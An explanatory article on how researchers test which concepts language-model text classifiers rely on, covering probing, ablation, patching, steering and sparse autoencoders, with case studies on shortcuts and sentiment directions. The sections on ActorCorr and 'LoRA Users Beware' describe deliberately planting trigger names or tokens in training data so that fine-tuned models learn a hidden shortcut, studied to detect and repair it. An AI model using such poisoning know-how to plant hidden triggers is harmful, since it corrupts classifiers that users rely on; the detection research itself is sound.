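# Which concepts large language models rely on when they classify sentences

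## What it means for a classifier to rely on a concept

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news story. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, do this well. Here, a *classifier* means a language model used to classify text.

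Accuracy on a test set measures how often a classifier's labels are right, but not what those labels depend on. A classifier may label a review positive because it contains praise. But if most of the training reviews that mention a certain actor were positive, the classifier may have learned to treat his name as a sign of a good review, and so mislabel a review that calls him wooden. Praise and the actor's name are both *concepts*, properties of a text that a person can name. The actor's name is also a *shortcut*, a concept that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. A classifier *relies* on a concept if changing the concept, with the rest of the text held fixed, would change the label or its probability.

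Holding the rest fixed is the hard part. Researchers can try to do this in the text or in the numbers the model computes from it, and each approach can fail in its own way.

### How a language model arrives at a label

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

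$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step. Attn is attention, which moves information from one token to another, and MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there. So $h_\ell$ is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. Later layers take their input from it, which makes it a convenient place to interfere: a change at one layer carries forward to the label.

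Developers can get a label from a language model in two ways. They can add an output layer with one score per label and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled texts. Or they can leave the model unchanged, prompt it for the sentiment of a text, and compare the scores of the label words as the next token. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used the second method on two small Qwen2.5 models and compared the log-probabilities of "positive" and "negative". When a model is prompted, the classifier is the model and the prompt together, so rewording the prompt can change its accuracy. When Khan and colleagues had the larger model write out its label under four wordings of the same instruction, its accuracy on film-review sentences ranged from 79.18% to 87.80%.

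Either way, the label usually comes from the residual stream at a single token. In a GPT-like model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the token just before the label can collect information from the whole text. BERT-like models, which process text in both directions, have a special classification token (CLS) whose final vector goes to the output layer. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, took activations from these two places because the model gathers sentence-level information there as it moves through its layers. In early layers, much of that information is still at the individual words, and some researchers look there instead. Khan and colleagues, for example, averaged over all the tokens of the text.

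### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A classifier relies on a concept when the label it predicts depends on that concept. A concept can be readable from the activations, or correlate with the predicted label, without the classifier relying on it.

Readability is what a *probe* tests. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict whether a concept is present, in the simplest case

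$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no concept $W$ amounts to a single direction $w$, and the projection of $h$ onto $w$ measures how strongly the concept shows. A direction of this kind, one that may correspond to a concept, is a *feature*. ("May", because the same concept can have other representations elsewhere in the model.)

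A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues list several reasons why this does not mean the model uses it: later layers may ignore the information, the probe may have learned something that is only correlated with the concept, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. A standard check for fitting noise is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Even a sound probe can mislead. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained a BiLSTM, an older kind of language network, on synthetic data in which one property was random noise, unrelated to the task. Probes still recovered the property well above chance, so the network had kept information that the task did not require.

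A concept can correlate with a classifier's labels, and be readable from its activations, even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 sentences positive, and praise alone decides the label. Exclamation marks occur in 45 of the 50 positive sentences and 5 of the 50 negative ones. Guessing "positive" whenever a sentence has an exclamation mark would match the classifier on 90 of the 100 sentences (45 positive ones with a mark and 45 negative ones without). A probe could very likely read the marks from the activations too. But deleting every exclamation mark would change none of the labels, while deleting the praise would change all 50 positive ones.

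We have to intervene to determine with certainty whether the classifier relies on the marks or the praise, because counting on the untouched sentences can't separate the two. The ten exceptions give a hint, but there would be fewer exceptions if the correlation were stronger, and none if it were perfect.

### Four interventions

*Text editing* changes the concept in a text and keeps the other words the same as far as possible. The unmodified classifier then labels the edited text, called a *counterfactual text*. Deleting words is the simplest edit, but it often leaves text no one would write, and the label may then change because the text is strange. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using a generative model to fill each gap with a plausible phrase. A control edit of similar length leaves the concept in place.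 If it changes the label as often, the concept was not the reason for the changes.

*Ablation* removes a feature from the activations. For a direction $w$, the new activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which has no component left along $w$. Researchers also ablate by overwriting an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning to the model. Any removal can push the activations into a region that the model rarely meets in ordinary use, so a drop in accuracy means little until one knows what an equally large removal of something irrelevant would have done.

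*Patching* replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different text. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The acting was superb" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The acting was dreadful" and overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones. Because the texts differ in only one word, the effect reflects the difference between superb and dreadful, not the grammar or topic they share. As a control, the researcher can patch from a text that differs as much but in another concept, which shows how much the disruption alone affects the label.

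*Steering* adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. The direction is often the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Steering needs a random direction of the same length for comparison, since a large enough change in almost any direction will have some effect. It is the weakest of the four as evidence of reliance. Khan and colleagues point out that if adding a direction changes the label, the model is sensitive to that direction but may not depend on it when labeling ordinary text.

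Ablation and steering both presuppose a direction. A probe or a difference of averages supplies one for a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works without such a list. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W^{enc}h + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W^{dec}z + b^{dec}.$$

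The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder adds up the columns of $W^{dec}$, weighted by their strengths, to get an approximation $\hat{h}$. Each column is a feature direction. The function $\sigma$ helps to keep $z$ sparse. In a common variant, the TopK SAE, it keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as the sparsity allows. It doesn't specify what the features should mean, so a person or another model has to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest, and the name can be wrong.

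Ablating feature $j$ means setting $z_j$ to zero and decoding again. Le Bail and colleagues compare the resulting label with the label from the full reconstruction $\hat{h}$, so they measure the feature's effect on a model running on an approximation of its own activations. This matters less when the approximation is more accurate.

### What a control of equal size can and cannot rule out

Steering experiments need a control because steering a model in a random direction can also change its output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered a language model towards and away from output of a type they called "social". Compared with no steering, steering in a single random direction lowered the rate of such output by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 points at twice that strength. The direction they were studying had much larger effects, but a study with no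 control could have mistaken a 7-point shift for an effect of the concept, when a random direction can produce a shift of that size.

Khan and colleagues compared removing a seven-dimensional space of emotion features with removing a random seven-dimensional space. In the smaller model, the emotion removal changed 4.66% of the activation's energy (its squared length), and the random removal changed 0.77%. To compare disturbances of equal size, they scaled down the emotion removal for each text until it matched the random one.

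Even then, a random direction is a weak control. *SteerCheck* (2026) notes that a direction drawn evenly from the whole space preserves only scale, while real activations vary mostly along a few directions. Stricter controls are drawn from those few directions, or built from the same examples with the labels scrambled. In its strictest comparison, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used controls that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the tested directions did. The tested directions still moved behaviour the intended way by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the effects of all the controls stayed near zero.

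None of this protects against two concepts that travel together. Go back to the invented sentences and suppose that the activation before the label contains a direction $p$ when there is praise and a direction $e$ when there is an exclamation mark. Let $p$ and $e$ have length one and stand at right angles, and let the label be positive whenever the amount of $p$ exceeds one half. A researcher looks for the exclamation-mark direction by taking a difference of averages. Of the sentences with a mark 90% contain praise, and of those without a mark 10% do, so the difference comes out as

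$$e + (0.9 - 0.1)\,p = e + 0.8\,p.$$

When the researcher ablates this direction from a sentence that has both praise and an exclamation mark, the amount of $p$ falls from 1 to about 0.12. The classifier's label changes to negative for all 45 such sentences. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a random change of the same size would hardly affect $p$, so the result passes the control. But the conclusion that the classifier relies on exclamation marks is false, as deleting the marks from the text would have shown. To avoid this error when intervening inside the model, the researcher needs texts in which one concept appears without the other, or erasure methods that account for the correlation.

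### Necessity and sufficiency

"The label depends on the concept" can mean that the label goes when the concept goes, or that the concept is enough to bring the label about. Balkır and colleagues illustrate the difference with "I hate women". For a good detector of hate speech, the word "women" should be fairly *necessary*, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be *sufficient*, since merely mentioning women is not hateful. Their definitions, for a text whose $i$-th word is $a$ and whose label is $y$, are

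$$N = P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big), \qquad S = P\big(f(c_{i\leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $c$ is a text drawn from the neighbourhood of the original, $a'$ is another word and $y'$ is the other label. $N$ is the chance that taking the word out changes the label. $S$ is the chance that putting it into a text with the other label produces $y$. A detector with high $S$ for "women" would flag harmless sentences about women. Using two numbers therefore helps distinguish faults that a single importance score would combine.

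Both are probabilities over a set of texts, and they can change with the set. In the invented example, praise is necessary for all 50 positive labels and exclamation marks are necessary for none. In a different hundred sentences, with neither praise nor complaint, exclamation marks might change the label. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise warn that patching results don't show how a model behaves on texts outside the set tested.

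Patching can test whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a classification, depending on the direction of the patch. Suppose a filter flags a comment only if it contains an insult *and* the insult has a human target. Patching the activations for either part from a harmless comment into a flagged one removes the flag, which shows that both parts are necessary. Patching only one part from a flagged comment into a harmless one that has neither doesn't trigger the flag, so a researcher who tried only this direction would miss the filter's reliance on both. Now suppose the filter flags any comment with a slur *or* a threat. If a comment has both, removing one doesn't remove the flag, so the filter can rely on a concept even when ablating it has little effect. Patching either one into a harmless comment does trigger the flag.

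In practice both properties come in degrees. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of sufficiency, under which a selected part of the input must by itself guarantee the predicted label. The paper derives upper limits on how far any method of selecting parts could achieve this. On most of the language, protein and molecule datasets it examined, no method could achieve full sufficiency. It would therefore be unreasonable to dismiss a concept because it does not determine the label by itself.

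### Measuring the effect

Three measures of effect recur in this work. The *logit difference* is the model's raw score for one label minus its raw score for another, and researchers report how much an intervention changes it. (It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the term that turns scores into probabilities cancels.) The *label-flip rate* is the share of texts whose predicted label changes. The *total variation distance* compares the label probabilities before the intervention, $q_k$, with those after it, $r_k$:

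$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - r_k|.$$

With two labels this is simply the change in the probability of either one.

Probability change, logit difference and label flips can disagree sharply about the size of an intervention's effect. If an intervention takes the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, the probability changes by 0.30 and the logit difference falls by about 1.8, but the label stays the same. If it takes the probability from 0.52 to 0.48, the probability changes by only 0.04 and the logit difference falls by only 0.16, but the label flips. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many texts were near the boundary to begin with. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the change in logit difference and the share of flipped predictions, and treats the logit difference as the better measure of how well a patch works. However, a fall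 in the logit difference doesn't show whether the favoured label lost support or its rival gained some. Experiments on factual recall in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also showed that logit difference and probability can disagree about where in a model the important activations are. Users of a classifier see the flips, so there is a good case for reporting them next to one of the graded measures.

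Whichever measure is used, averaging over all texts can make a rare concept look unimportant. In a second invented example, a concept occurs in 5 of 100 sentences, and removing it flips the label in 4 of them. The effect is 4% over all sentences but 80% over those that contain the concept. Le Bail and colleagues call these the global and the conditional effect, following the distinction in causal inference between the average treatment effect and the average effect on the treated. If removal does nothing where the concept is absent, the global effect is the conditional effect times the concept's frequency, here 0.80 × 0.05. If a concept occurs in 80 of the 100 sentences and removing it flips the label in 4 of them, the global effect is still 4%, but the conditional effect is only 5%.

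The global figure is the right one for estimating how many labels would change in a whole collection. The conditional figure is better for judging whether the classifier relies on the concept when it is present, and Le Bail and colleagues use it to compare methods without penalising rare features. But it is based on fewer texts, so it can be imprecise. With 4 flips in 5 sentences, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 28% to 99%.

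## Actor names in film reviews: a shortcut planted on purpose

Researchers usually can't be certain whether a classifier has learned a particular shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one themselves so that they knew what a method for detecting shortcuts ought to find. They inserted actor names into film reviews so that each name went with one sentiment, fine-tuned GPT-2 (a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019) on the result, and then looked for the parts of the model that responded to the names.

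### The dataset and the test

The reviews come from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. In ActorCorr, a modified version, a "Good" actor appears in positive training reviews and a "Bad" actor in negative ones. Two settings control the shortcut's strength. Its *frequency* is the share of training reviews that contain it, and its *purity* is how often the name appears with its usual sentiment.

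The prompt gives the model two options, A and B, one for each sentiment, and the model answers with a letter. The label is therefore a single next token, and the logit difference between the two letters measures how strongly the model favours one sentiment.

Each test review has three versions that express the same opinion: the original, one with the Good actor's name inserted, and one with the Bad actor's name inserted. In a negative review, the Good actor's name conflicts with the reviewer's opinion and the Bad actor's name matches it. The version with the matching name serves as the control edit because it also contains an inserted name.

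When the actor's name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points, even though the text still contained the reviewer's full opinion of the film. The model therefore relies on the name in the sense defined earlier, and editing the text is enough to show this. The experiments on the model's internals examine how the name affects the label.

### How rare or unreliable the shortcut can be

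Eshuijs and colleagues found that 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the training set, were enough for GPT-2 to learn the shortcut. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to catch something this rare. If 0.3% of test reviews contained a planted name that contradicted the text, and accuracy on those reviews were 33 points lower, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points (0.33 × 0.3%). If the test set had the same correlation as the training data, the name would mostly agree with the text, and accuracy might even rise slightly.

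At a frequency of 1%, or roughly 240 reviews, the name almost determined the label. The model correctly labelled only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews with the Good actor.

At 80% purity, where one in five training reviews containing the name had the opposite sentiment, the shortcut still lowered accuracy by 4 points. Even a classifier that weighs evidence sensibly should lose some accuracy this way. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a name that is positive 80% of the time multiplies the odds of "positive" by four. Suppose a review's text alone makes "negative" 90% likely. Adding the Good actor's name changes the odds of "negative" from 9:1 to 9:4, so "negative" is still the better guess, at 69%. If the text alone makes "negative" only 70% likely, the odds go from 7:3 to 7:12 and the label flips. A sensible classifier would therefore misjudge some ambiguous reviews but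 still get the clear ones right, so a loss of 4 points is unremarkable. The result at 1% frequency is much worse, because there the name overrode the text of nearly every review, presumably including many that were plainly hostile.

The reviews containing the name also contain praise or complaint, so GPT-2 could learn from those instead. One likely reason it learns the name is that a name is the same few tokens every time, while praise takes many forms and is sometimes sarcastic. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studied classifiers trained on data in which two features always appear together, and found that they usually learn the stronger one. But a feature's strength for a probe was only weakly related to its strength for a fine-tuned model, so a developer can't safely save compute by using a probe to predict which shortcut fine-tuning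 will pick up.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching replaces an activation and lets the change spread through everything downstream. This shows that a component matters but not where its output goes. *Path patching* tests a single route, from a sending component to a receiving one, and it takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on one text and save the activations.
2. Run it on a second text, for instance the same review with a different actor's name, and save those activations too.
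3. Run it on the first text again, but give the receiver the sender's output from the second text. Everything off the chosen route keeps its value from the first pass.

This is possible because the residual stream is a running sum, in which the researcher can swap one term. If the sender's output is $o_s$ on the first text and $o'_s$ on the second, and the receiver's usual input is $x_r$, the patched input is

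$$\tilde{x}_r = x_r - o_s + o'_s.$$

If the logit difference changes, this route carries information about the name. When the receiver is the final output, the test measures the sender's direct effect on the label. A researcher can then make the important components the next receivers and work backwards from the label to the words. The components and routes found this way form a *circuit*.

### From the name to the label

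The circuit that Eshuijs and colleagues found has two main stages. Early MLP layers process the tokens of the name and retrieve information about the actor. Much later, a few attention heads turn this information into a score for one of the labels. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head separately determines which tokens it takes information from. Eshuijs and colleagues call the late heads in this circuit *label heads*. The most important was head 11.2, meaning head 2 in layer 11. Counting starts at zero, so layer 11 is the last layer in the 12-layer version of GPT-2.

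The paper describes the label heads as making premature decisions, because each token in GPT-2 can draw only on earlier ones. If an actor's name comes in the second sentence of a review, the activations at the name contain nothing about later sentences, so a label head that takes its score from the name is using information computed without the rest of the review. Other components can add evidence from the whole text at the last token, but that evidence has to outweigh a score that already favors one label.

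Patching the whole circuit restored about 57% of the name's effect in one case and 69% in the other, which is a lot for a handful of components. Some of the rest may go through other heads whose individual effects are too small to stand out, and some may depend on combinations of components that have little effect one at a time. The circuit is therefore a main route from name to label, but it doesn't account for the whole effect.

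### Tracing a head's output back to words

Path patching needs a second text in which the suspected concept is different, so the researcher has to suspect something first. *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA) starts from the label heads instead and traces their output back to the tokens it came from. The arithmetic is simple because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. In outline, token $j$ contributes

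$$s_j = a_j\,(u_A - u_B)^\top W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the logit difference between A and B. Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $a_j$ is the attention that the last token pays to it. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from a token and what it writes to the residual stream, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output directions for the two letters. A token gets a high score only if the head attends to it *and* what the head takes from it favours one of the labels. Attention alone would not be enough, since a head can attend to a token and take little from it that affects the label.

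If the highest scores in review after review fall on a person's name, something is wrong, and a researcher can notice this without suspecting that name beforehand. Eshuijs and colleagues report that HTA was effective at detecting the planted names. However, by the last layer, the activation at a token also holds information from earlier in the text, so a high score on a surname could partly reflect an insult just before it. Only editing the text would show whether it does.

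HTA also covers only what goes through the chosen heads, and the patching results suggest that a good part of the effect goes elsewhere. A shortcut that mostly bypassed the label heads could get low scores and still change many labels.

### Switching the heads off

If the label heads carry the shortcut, switching them off should make the model rely on it less. A contradicting name lowered accuracy by 30 points with the heads active, but by only 6 points with them switched off.

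Accuracy can recover this much even though the circuit accounted for only 57% and 69% of the effect, because a label changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. Suppose the text of a negative review favours "negative" by 2 units of logit difference and the Good actor's name pushes 3 units the other way. The model answers "positive", by 1 unit. Removing 60% of the push leaves 1.2 units, so the model answers "negative", by 0.8, even though 40% of the name's influence remains. This is enough for someone who only needs correct labels, but it doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the name, which could still flip the label of an ambiguous review.

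Patching the circuit tests whether these components are sufficient to produce the effect, and switching the heads off tests whether they are necessary for it. The results show that they are largely sufficient and largely necessary. This is good evidence in the case of a planted shortcut, because the text edits had already shown that the name changes the label, and the name has no other connection with the sentiment.

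### Shortcuts in larger classifiers

All of these results come from one small model, one kind of shortcut and one task. When Eshuijs and colleagues compared separately trained models, the leading heads were different. The finding about head 11.2 therefore applies to one particular trained model, and anyone who wanted to repair another would have to search for its leading heads again. Research on larger models gives mixed support to the more general claim that a few late heads turn a shortcut into a label.

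Larger models also learn planted shortcuts. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted single tokens in the training data of classifiers built on LLaMA-3, OpenELM and Snowflake Arctic, using IMDB and three other datasets. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. In one experiment, where the planted token was a date, the base model put 14,003 texts in class 0 and 10,997 in class 1. *LoRA Users Beware* reports that the split became 24,686 to 314 after training with a date tied to class 0, and 512 to 24,488 with a date tied to class 1. In both cases, about 98% or more of the texts were assigned to the class tied to the date. All the training samples had been modified, an extreme setting that can't be compared directly with the 72 reviews in ActorCorr. The result does show that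 a larger model won't necessarily ignore a meaningless token by itself.

Late attention heads also appear in larger models, in a task close to classification. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". They compared the scores (logits) of two candidate answers. The models preferred the right answer 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Adding "not" still shifted the difference between the logits in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, so the models were processing the negation, but something else outweighed it.

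That something else was largely attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept ("frog" after "not an amphibian"). Zhou and colleagues restricted the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards to taking information only from the first token and the current one. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Damage to the model is unlikely to explain these gains, because it would tend to push accuracy on a choice between two answers towards 50%, not well above it. The figures are somewhat optimistic, since they come from the starting layer that worked best in each model, and accuracy was still far below that on prompts without a negation. This shortcut also differs from the one in ActorCorr in that nobody planted it. Zhou and colleagues trace it to the models' original training, before any fine-tuning.

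Other shortcuts are spread across more heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model that often relied on names when it should have relied on descriptions, and found no single head responsible. Replacing the outputs of the ten most influential heads with their averages lowered the rate of shortcut answers only from 75.0% to 66.9%, and replacing twenty lowered it to 65.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so even this small improvement is uncertain. On a different sample, doing the same to all 16 heads of layer 12 lowered the rate more, from 66.9% to 54.7%. A repair like the one in GPT-2 would have achieved little in this model.

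Editing the text can reveal a shortcut even when nobody knows which of the model's components cause it. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They prompted the model twice for each summary, changing only the word in the prompt that gave the patient's gender and keeping the summary the same. The share of answers that changed ranged from 9.7% to 53.5% depending on the disease, with 35.1% for diabetes and the highest figure for hypertension. Some of these answers were probably close calls that another small change to the prompt would also have flipped. Still, the researchers chose diseases for which gender should make no difference to the diagnosis.

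The remedy works without knowing what the shortcut is or where it is. It compares which answer the model favours at an early layer and at a late one, and uses the change to decide whether to strengthen that preference, oppose it or leave the answer alone. Across all 16 diseases, this corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed when the gender word changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%.

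## Sentiment in film reviews: removing one direction

A classifier of film reviews should ignore an actor's name but rely on sentiment, which researchers don't have to plant in the data. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction that represents sentiment in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of small open models. They then removed that direction and counted how many labels changed. Later studies, including one from 2026, follow much the same steps.

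### Five ways to find the direction

Tigges and colleagues generated short reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. They recorded the activation at the adjective and applied five methods:

- *Mean difference* subtracts the average activation on negative reviews from the average on positive ones.
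- *K-means* sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels. The direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- *Principal component analysis* (PCA), which doesn't use the labels either, takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
- *Logistic regression* trains a probe and uses its weights.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the direction for which swapping the amount along it, between a positive and a negative review, changes the model's answer most.

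Only DAS takes the model's output into account.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.726 (K-means and DAS) to 0.991 (mean difference and logistic regression). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods give noisy approximations of one underlying direction. That is reasonable, but a similarity of 0.726 still means an angle of about 43 degrees, which is large enough to matter.

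The direction also tracks sentiment outside the template. The researchers took tokens from ordinary web text that lay at either extreme of the direction and had GPT-4 classify each as positive or negative. GPT-4's labels matched the direction in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. The researchers also tried 27 examples of negation. In "Don't doubt it", "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side by the tenth layer. Between 78% and 100% of the examples flipped this way, so the direction reflects a word's meaning in context and not just whether the word is pleasant.

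### Swapping sentiment between two reviews

None of this shows that the model uses the direction. To test that, Tigges and colleagues patched only the activation's component along the direction. They tested Pythia-1.4b on 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment labels, keeping only phrases that the model already classified correctly. The table gives the share of answers that flipped at the best layer for each method.

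| Method | Template reviews | SST phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions work well on the template, but on real phrases the DAS direction flips three times as many answers as the next best one. Perhaps DAS found the direction the model uses and the other methods were somewhat off. Or, because its training rewards changing the answer, DAS may have found a direction that pushes the output in a way that ordinary text rarely does. Tigges and colleagues warn of this second possibility. It remains open even though DAS had not trained on SST, which rules out simple overfitting to those phrases as the explanation for its success.

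In GPT-2 small, a single direction doesn't carry all the information about sentiment. Patching the sentiment direction at the adjective and verb, within the circuit for the template task, flipped 58.3% of the answers, while patching the whole activation at the same positions flipped 97%.

### Removing the direction

For a direction $v$ of length one, the ablation formula becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

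Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a positive review with activation $h = (2, 1)$. The amount along $v$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so

$$h' = (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

A negative review with activation $(0.2, -1.4)$ has a component of $0.12 - 1.12 = -1$ along $v$, and removing it also leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The two reviews' activations differed only along $v$, so they are identical after the ablation. Any difference perpendicular to $v$ would have remained.

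For the main ablation experiment, Tigges and colleagues used a larger model, Pythia-2.8b. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each SST review and compared the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative". They kept only reviews with at least one comma that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

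The paper reports that ablating this direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Guessing between two labels gives about 50% accuracy, so the model started about 50 points above chance and lost 38 of them. The logit difference fell by 71%.

This effect is large, but the direction was removed everywhere, including at the last token, just before the answer. At that token, the direction may represent the word "positive" that the model is about to produce rather than the sentiment of the review. Removing it would then lower accuracy however the model had arrived at its answer. The researchers' next experiment avoids most of this problem because it does not remove the direction at the last token.

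### Sentiment stored at commas

When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction only at the commas, accuracy fell by 18 points. That is 36% of the original 50-point margin above chance, and 47% of the 38 points lost when they removed the direction everywhere. The commas account for a smaller share of the effect on the logit difference, the score underlying the labels, which fell by 18% with the comma ablation and 71% with the full one, a ratio of about a quarter.

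Commas have no sentiment of their own, but they often end clauses, which makes them convenient places to store a summary of the clause. The model can then use that summary when it processes later tokens, instead of going back to each word. Tigges and colleagues call this the *summarization motif* and compare it to the CLS token in BERT, though nobody designed the comma for this purpose. When they replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation, accuracy fell by 19 points, about the same as before. Most of what the commas contributed to the label therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

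A second task separates the effect of the commas from that of the words more clearly. Pythia-2.8b was given short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and had to predict whether one of them would feel excited or nervous about an invitation. The researchers swapped information between versions of the story with the preferences reversed. Swapping it only at the words of the phrase lowered the logit difference by 38%, swapping it only at the comma lowered it by 37%, and swapping it at both lowered it by 75%. They held the attention patterns fixed because the model could otherwise have attended less to the altered commas.

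The summaries mattered more as the stories got longer. In versions where a period ended each phrase, swapping the periods had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Punctuation doesn't play this role in every model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer true, false or unknown to questions about short sets of facts and rules. They then zeroed either the activations at the periods and question marks or all the others. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's.

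The periods are the better comparison with Tigges and colleagues' commas, because the question mark comes at the end of these prompts, where one would expect information to collect anyway. In GPT-2, periods were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient there. When Chauhan and colleagues patched the first period in DeepSeek at layer 4 with one from another prompt, the model's answer matched the other prompt about 60% of the time, but the same kind of patch had almost no effect in Gemma. These are reasoning tasks, so Gemma might still summarise sentiment at commas. But a researcher ablating sentiment in a new model can't assume that the commas are the right place to do it.

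### The valence axis of 2026

Radwan (2026) found a sentiment direction without using any positive or negative labels. For *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan prepared about 50 short passages for each of nine categories (eight emotions, such as joy and fear, and a neutral one) and averaged the model's activations within each category. The direction along which the nine averages vary most is the *valence axis*, where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant something is. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a random positive SST sentence scored higher on this axis than a random negative one 77% of the time. A probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences ranked the pair correctly 83% of the time.

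Radwan then used the formula above to remove the axis at every layer and token, and measured accuracy on 872 sentences from SST-2, the two-label version of SST. As a control, Radwan removed three random directions in each model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss from removing the axis | Average loss from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | 5.5 points | 0.15 points |
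| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | 15.8 points | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | 37.2 points | 0.08 points |

The models lost about 15%, 46% and 99% of their accuracy above chance (50%), the same measure as the 76% figure. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points on average. However, Radwan matched the random directions to the axis only in length, and removing the axis probably takes out more of the activation's energy than removing a random direction does. Khan and colleagues corrected for this difference in their emotion experiments.

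The bigger problem is that these figures don't measure the models' own labels. Radwan trained a separate logistic-regression probe on the activations of the unaltered model and used it to read sentiment from the altered one. The ablation shows that the probe depends on the axis, but the model might not use the axis when asked for a label.

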